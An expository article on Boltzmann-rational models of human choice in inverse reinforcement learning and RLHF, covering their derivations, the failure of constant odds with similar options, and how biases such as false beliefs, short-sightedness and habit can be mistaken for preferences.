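Economists reached the formula by another route. In a random utility model, each option's utility is the sum of a value that the analyst can describe and a random term, and the person chooses the option with the highest utility. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used normally distributed terms in 1927 to model choices between two options. If the terms are instead independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

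*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the Boltzmann choice rule from Gumbel variables. The highest of several Gumbel variables with locations v1, v2 and so on is another Gumbel variable, with location ln(exp(v1) + exp(v2) + ...). A choice among many options therefore reduces to a comparison between one option and the best of the rest. The difference between two Gumbel variables with equal spread follows a logistic distribution, so the first option is chosen with probability exp(v1) / (exp(v1) + exp(v2) + ...).

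The location parameter of the highest variable's distribution is also the "soft" maximum in the causal entropy recursion. If the person draws new random terms with mean zero at every step, the economists' equations and the maximum entropy equations are identical. John Rust used this kind of model in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines, 21 years before Ziebart and colleagues published their method. Daniel McFadden, who had developed the version for one-off choices, recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

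John Yellott proved in 1977 that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that gives constant odds when there are three or more options and the random terms are independent and identically distributed. Evidence against constant odds is therefore also evidence against Gumbel noise of this kind.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice in economics and uses the random term to represent benefits that the person can see and the analyst cannot. On this account, nobody at the fork makes a mistake, and the probabilities describe only the analyst's ignorance. A psychologist could instead treat the term as an error in judging the options, which would make some choices mistakes. Both accounts predict the same frequencies, so we cannot tell which is right by recording more choices.

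### The cost of thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the most direct support for reading the formula as a model of mistakes. Their decision-maker starts with default probabilities, p0, and can improve on them only by processing information, which has a cost. They assume that this cost depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps and is higher for less probable events. These assumptions lead to a logarithmic cost, and the decision-maker maximises

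expected value − (1/beta) × Σ p ln(p / p0).

The solution is p proportional to p0 × exp(beta × value). Beta now measures how cheap it is to think.

Suppose a1 is better than the alternative by 2.197, beta is 1, and the person chooses each action half the time by default. Choosing a1 90% of the time carries a penalty of 0.37, and always choosing it carries a penalty of 0.69. Going from 90% to 100% would add 0.32 to the penalty but only 0.22 to the expected value, so the person stops at 90% and accepts an occasional error.

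This argument yields the plain Boltzmann formula only if the person starts out equally likely to choose each option. If they already take the first road nine times in ten out of habit, a nine-to-one record is consistent with no difference in reward between the roads. An analyst who leaves this starting tendency, p0, out of the model would mistake the habit for a preference.

Another worry is that working out how much thought a decision deserves could be harder than the decision itself. Ortega and Braun reply that a person can avoid this problem by looking at options at random, keeping the best one so far and stopping when their resources run out. Beta then acts like the number of options examined. A theorem shows that the choice probabilities from this procedure and from the Boltzmann model converge as that number grows. But with many samples both put nearly all the probability on the best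 option, so we learn little from the theorem about people who examine only a few.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take a simpler approach. They assume that a person falls short of the best possible reward by some average amount, and choose the most even distribution over the person's options consistent with that shortfall. The result is the Boltzmann formula, in which a larger shortfall means a smaller beta. They conclude that Boltzmann rationality is equivalent to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. That conclusion is too strong, because somebody who always takes the first acceptable option could have the same average shortfall and a very different pattern of choices. The distribution is spread evenly because the analyst doesn't know how the person chooses.

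### Axioms for building an agent

Pitis derives the whole soft recursion from axioms. These include Luce's condition, the requirement that better actions be more likely, and a new requirement that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. It follows that having a choice is valuable in itself. Two equally good actions are together worth ln 2 / beta more than either one alone, and the shared turn received this same bonus in the three-route example.

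Pitis acknowledges that the new condition is strong and that the result depends heavily on it. The axioms are rules for designing an agent, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people choose. A designer who accepts the axioms should build an agent that follows the soft recursion, but the theorem is not evidence that a human demonstrator follows it.

### Ten paraphrases and one other answer

Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's condition in 1960 because it mishandles similar options. Pitis gives a modern example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann formula gives each answer equal probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the distinct answer about 9%. With enough paraphrases, the model would almost certainly choose one of them.

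The error also occurs when inferring rewards from choices. Suppose people choose between the two meanings at random and, if they choose the first, pick one of its ten wordings at random. They then choose the distinct answer 50% of the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the distinct answer's reward is ln 10 / beta higher than each paraphrase's, although all eleven answers are equally good.

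Economists responded with the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups that the analyst must choose in advance. The person chooses a group and then an option within it, and each stage has its own beta. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* works through the standard example of a car, a red bus and a blue bus that all take the same time. The car's probability is 1 / (1 + 2^r), where r is the beta for choosing between groups divided by the beta for choosing between buses. When r is 1, this is the ordinary formula and the car gets one third. As r approaches zero, the car's share rises to a half. If ten paraphrases replace the two buses, the 2 becomes 10, and with r at 0.5 the distinct answer gets 24%.

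Robot movements rarely fall into distinct groups, because countless paths differ by only a few millimetres. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the exponential for each path by that path's total similarity to all the available paths. Ten identical paths then have the same combined probability as one such path would have alone. The method builds on a rule in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it.

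Bobu and colleagues tested their similarity model by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right, as short as the original ones. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, a statistically significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity model's. With so few people, though, the true share could easily be somewhat below 47.5%.

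In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred rewards best from demonstrators who followed it, and that the Boltzmann model inferred too little from a path with many near-copies and too much from an unusual one. The similarity model's advantage was less clear with real demonstrations on a robot arm. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different samples of alternative paths, the similarity model's results varied less than the Boltzmann model's for single demonstrations in two of three tasks, but varied more when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. The similarity model also depends on the analyst choosing a measure of similarity that matches how people see the options.

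Researchers disagree about how often constant odds fail outside such examples. Breitmoser argues that most of the contrary evidence comes from experiments designed to study similarity, while *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* describes violations as well documented in groups and individuals. Breitmoser's point does little to support assuming constant odds in inverse reinforcement learning, because a demonstrator choosing a path nearly always has many similar alternatives.

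### From demonstrations to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, relies on comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two answers and pick the better one, a program fits a reward to their picks, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. The fitting step typically uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

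P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and beta absorbed into the rewards. Debreu's objection also applies here. Pitis cites a 2023 result that a reward fitted this way can rank answers wrongly when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates.

Jeon and colleagues extended the approach to many other kinds of human behaviour. The analyst lists the options a person had, works out which robot behaviour each one stands for, and applies the Boltzmann formula to the rewards of those behaviours. For example, switching a robot off stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, while leaving it alone stands for the path it was about to complete. The analyst can therefore treat pressing the switch as a comparison between the two. Jeon and colleagues handle physical corrections and spoken instructions in the same way. For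 a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and they warn that a wrong guess about this set can lead to worse inferences.

The argument from constant odds to the exponential fails when there are only two options. Luce's condition then holds automatically, because there is no third option to change the odds, and the step that multiplies two sets of odds needs three options. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the difference in value would satisfy the condition. One alternative is Thurstone's normal noise, which gives different rewards. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to D 99% of the time. The second gap in reward is 2.09 times as large as the first under the Bradley–Terry formula, but 1.82 times as large under normal noise.

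Overlapping comparisons could in principle show whether the Bradley–Terry formula or normal noise is right. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A would beat C 98.8% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 99.5% under normal noise. Telling these two rates apart would take well over a thousand judgements of A against C.

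## Which human errors does a Boltzmann model mistake for preferences?

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that in every state, people take better actions more often than worse ones. If someone makes the same mistake most of the time, the model treats the mistake as a preference.

A good fit doesn't rule this out. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward, provided the analyst puts no restrictions on the reward. To find one, set

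Q(s,a) = (1/beta) ln P(a | s)

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − gamma × (expected highest Q in the next state).

The second line makes Q the true Q* for that reward, so the Boltzmann formula returns the observed probabilities. This works equally well for a careful planner and for somebody reading the map upside down. If the analyst allows only rewards built from a few features, the model may fit a biased person's behavior badly, but the analyst can't tell from the bad fit whether the features or the model of the person is wrong.

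### A false belief at the fork

Suppose the person at the fork prefers state 2 to state 1 by 0.244 a step, but wrongly believes that a1 leads to state 2. With beta at 1, they take a1 nine times in ten. An analyst who knows where the roads lead sees the same record as before and again infers that R1 exceeds R2 by 0.244, which is the right size but the wrong sign. The model also treats the one choice of a2 as the error, although it was the only trip that took the person to the state they preferred.

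More observations only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The standard error of the estimated log odds is 1/√(n × 0.9 × 0.1) for n choices, which is about 1.05 for 10 choices and 0.105 for 1,000. With 10 choices, the 95% confidence interval for R1 − R2 runs from 0.01 to 0.47, so the analyst might still have doubts. With 1,000, it runs from 0.22 to 0.27, even though the true value is −0.244. Someone choosing between two pension funds might not discover the mistake for decades, whereas a driver would notice it on arrival.

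Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related limit for a program that chooses the environments in which it watches a person. They consider a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task and so acts on a reward close to the true one. Part of the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rest, roughly the demonstrator's own shortfall, remains however many demonstrations the program collects.

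Watching the person in other environments could still help explain their choice at the fork. Villin and colleagues assume that a single mistaken reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment. A false belief about one signpost doesn't fit that assumption, because it wouldn't affect the person's choice at a fork where they can see both destinations.

### Short sight, temptation and habit

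Some people know the map but don't plan far enough ahead. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example on a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top reward is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann demonstrator would take that path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so an analyst using the model draws that conclusion even if the top reward is far larger.

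People also change their minds in predictable ways. With a constant discount factor, every extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, so getting closer to two rewards never reverses a preference between them. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, which can reverse the preference. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut shop worth 6 is five steps from home, and a vegetarian café worth 10 is three steps further on. At home, the person values the café at 10/9 and the doughnuts at 6/6, but at the door of the doughnut shop they value the doughnuts at 6 and the café at 10/4.

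Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied cases like this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. An analyst who assumes a constant discount factor may conclude from such a trip that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences and biases together, so their program could explain that the person planned to reach the café but gave in to temptation. Volunteers who saw the same choices also attributed them to systematic errors. But to call buying the doughnuts an error, the analyst must also judge that the plan made at home expresses what the person really wants better than the choice at the door does.

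Habits cause a different problem, because Ramachandran and Amir's formula treats every choice as independent. Suppose a person picks a road once, with a one in ten chance of picking the worse one, and then sticks to it. If the person takes a1 ten times, the last nine choices add no information, so the odds that state 1 is better remain 9 to 1. An analyst who treats them as ten separate decisions puts the odds at about 3.5 billion (9^10) to 1.

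*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions, so its model predicts that a person who makes a mistake once is likely to repeat it. The model predicted how people play a cooperative cooking game about as well as models trained to imitate human players, with far less data. It predicted behaviour from a known reward, though, which is easier than inferring an unknown reward from behaviour.

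### What the model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how a person can depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong. They used two criteria for a correct reward: the weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and must use another.

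The Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person's most likely actions are exactly the ones with the highest Q*. The probabilities need not follow an exponential. Suppose the person at the fork misreads the signs on four trips in ten. They then take a2 58% of the time, and the analyst correctly infers that state 2 is better. If they misread the signs more than half the time, the analyst wrongly infers that state 2 is worse.

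The analyst can recover the right ranking of all policies only if the person also follows a Boltzmann policy, so the analyst can be wrong about beta but nothing else. Beta may depend on the reward function as a whole, which allows for people who don't become more consistent when all the stakes rise together, but it must be the same in every state. If the person misreads the signs at a fork four times in ten, the analyst infers a gap of 0.036 between the two states instead of 0.244. A machine that used this estimate to choose between getting the fork right and getting some other junction right would undervalue the fork by a factor of nearly seven.

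By either standard, the optimality model fails under any misspecification. The maximum causal entropy model recovers the right ranking only if the weight on entropy is the only thing wrong. An analyst also can't safely use the Boltzmann model for a person who follows the causal entropy model, because that person's bonus for having several good options can lead them to usually choose a slightly worse action.

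These theorems assume unlimited data and require exact agreement, so a reward that misranks two nearly equal policies counts as a failure. The analyst must also know where each action leads and which discount factor the person uses. Suppose the first road is worth 1 straight away, state 1 is worth nothing, and state 2 is worth 0.2 a step. A person with a gamma of 0.5 values state 2 at only 0.2 in total, so they usually take the first road. An analyst who knows the first road's value but assumes a gamma of 0.9 infers that state 2 is worth 0.022 a step, a ninth of its true value. This error makes the first road look better even for a patient person, who should take the second.

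In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount factor or map would still give similar policies. But in their 2024 paper, which measures how far apart two rewards are, they concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

### How much harm does the wrong model do?

Nobody can look up a real person's reward function, so Chan and colleagues simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew. They began with the Bellman update, the standard recursion for optimal values:

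V(s) = maximum over actions of the expected [reward + gamma × V(next state)].

They then altered one part at a time. Changing the maximum produces random slips, changing the probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the reward produces loss aversion. Changing how the person treats the future produces short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting.

Chan and colleagues tested these simulated people in 20 random environments of 10 states each. A program observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior over 64 possible rewards, one of which was the true one. They scored it by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator when the person had another bias could give a higher loss than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The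 increase in loss from using the wrong model was also far larger than the differences in loss between correctly modelled biases.

At the fork, an analyst who learns from the behaviour can do worse than one who keeps the prior. If the prior gives each state an equal chance of being the better one, ignoring the behaviour gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. After the person with the false belief chooses a1 nine times and a2 once, the analyst who learns from these choices has odds of 43 million to one against the truth, which gives a log loss of 17.6.

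Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct model of a person can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if the person's biases are chosen to do as much harm as possible. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model.

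The fork illustrates both results. If a small bias raises the probability of a1 from 99.9% to 99.999%, the behaviour hardly changes, but the log odds rise from 6.9 to 11.5, and they would grow without limit as the probability approached 100%. If the probability stays between 5% and 95%, a change of one percentage point moves the log odds by at most 0.21, so improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward. But such a bound gives little protection against the false belief, which moves the probability of a1 from 10% to 90%.

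### When the analyst knows the bias

An analyst with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues found that this was true of every bias except loss aversion, at least at some strength. They also simulated a driver joining a lane of traffic under four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the analyst learned almost nothing, with a log loss of 1.38, about the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. That difference in behaviour reduced the log loss to 0.69.

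The analyst's model of the bias need not be perfect. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, modelled forgetting with a simulated person who has to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it and go to the matching exit. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. When the chance is 70%, the person goes back to look again, and an analyst who assumed perfect memory might mistake this for a preference for that room. Their program estimates the rate of forgetting from 100 steps of behaviour, with an average error of less than 0.01. But it is given the maze, the form of the forgetting and what the person wants, and the simulated people forget in exactly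 the way it assumes.

### Trusting some choices less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann formula but give each judgement its own beta. A language model estimates the probability that a person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate means a lower beta. They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, and simulated the human judgements by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed beta gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with varying betas.

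Lowering beta makes a choice count for less but never reverses it. At the fork, the estimate will favour state 2 only if the beta for the nine choices of a1 is less than a ninth of the beta for the one choice of a2. The analyst therefore has to know which choices to distrust. In this experiment, the researchers used the language model to identify them, after correcting it with 20 labelled examples of each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model judged correctly more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it judged little better than chance.

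Kim and colleagues keep every reward under which each demonstrator's shortfall is within a declared limit. This method can handle some mistakes that most people make. They built a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could save time. Each of 20 demonstrators knew about only one portal, so 19 of them ignored any given portal. A maximum entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, so adding demonstrators helped it little. Under its inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20. With declared limits, that shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043.

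Declared limits help less at the fork, where there is only one demonstrator. The person with the false belief loses 0.9 × 9 × 0.244, or 1.98, compared with someone who always reaches state 2. A declared limit of 0.9 would therefore exclude the true reward. A limit of 2 keeps it in the set, but also keeps rewards that make state 1 better than state 2 by as much as 2.2.

### Can the analyst learn the bias from behaviour?

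The memory model, the language model's warnings and the declared limits all add information that isn't in the recorded choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that preferences can't be inferred without some such addition. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and point out that many reward-planner pairs produce the same behaviour. The nine-to-one record at the fork fits someone who wants state 1 and usually chooses well, but it fits equally well someone who wants state 2 and usually chooses badly, or someone who doesn't care and takes a1 out of habit.

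Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate preferences from mistakes. Each explanation pairs a reward, which represents what the person wants, with a planner, which turns that reward into actions, and some absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. For example, putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, but implies that the person wanted to avoid everything they actually wanted. An analyst therefore needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and can't get it from behaviour alone.

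Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) offer a partial reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to copy the person's planner, assuming that the person plans the same way in every task. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann say assumptions of this kind are necessary, but these assume less than a full model of the bias would. At the fork, the analyst could offer the person a large prize for reaching state 2. If the person still took a1, the analyst could detect the false belief.

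The gains in Shah and colleagues' experiments were very limited. Chan and colleagues report that Shah's group attributed this to the neural network being more brittle than exact planning. A better network might reduce the error, but Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.
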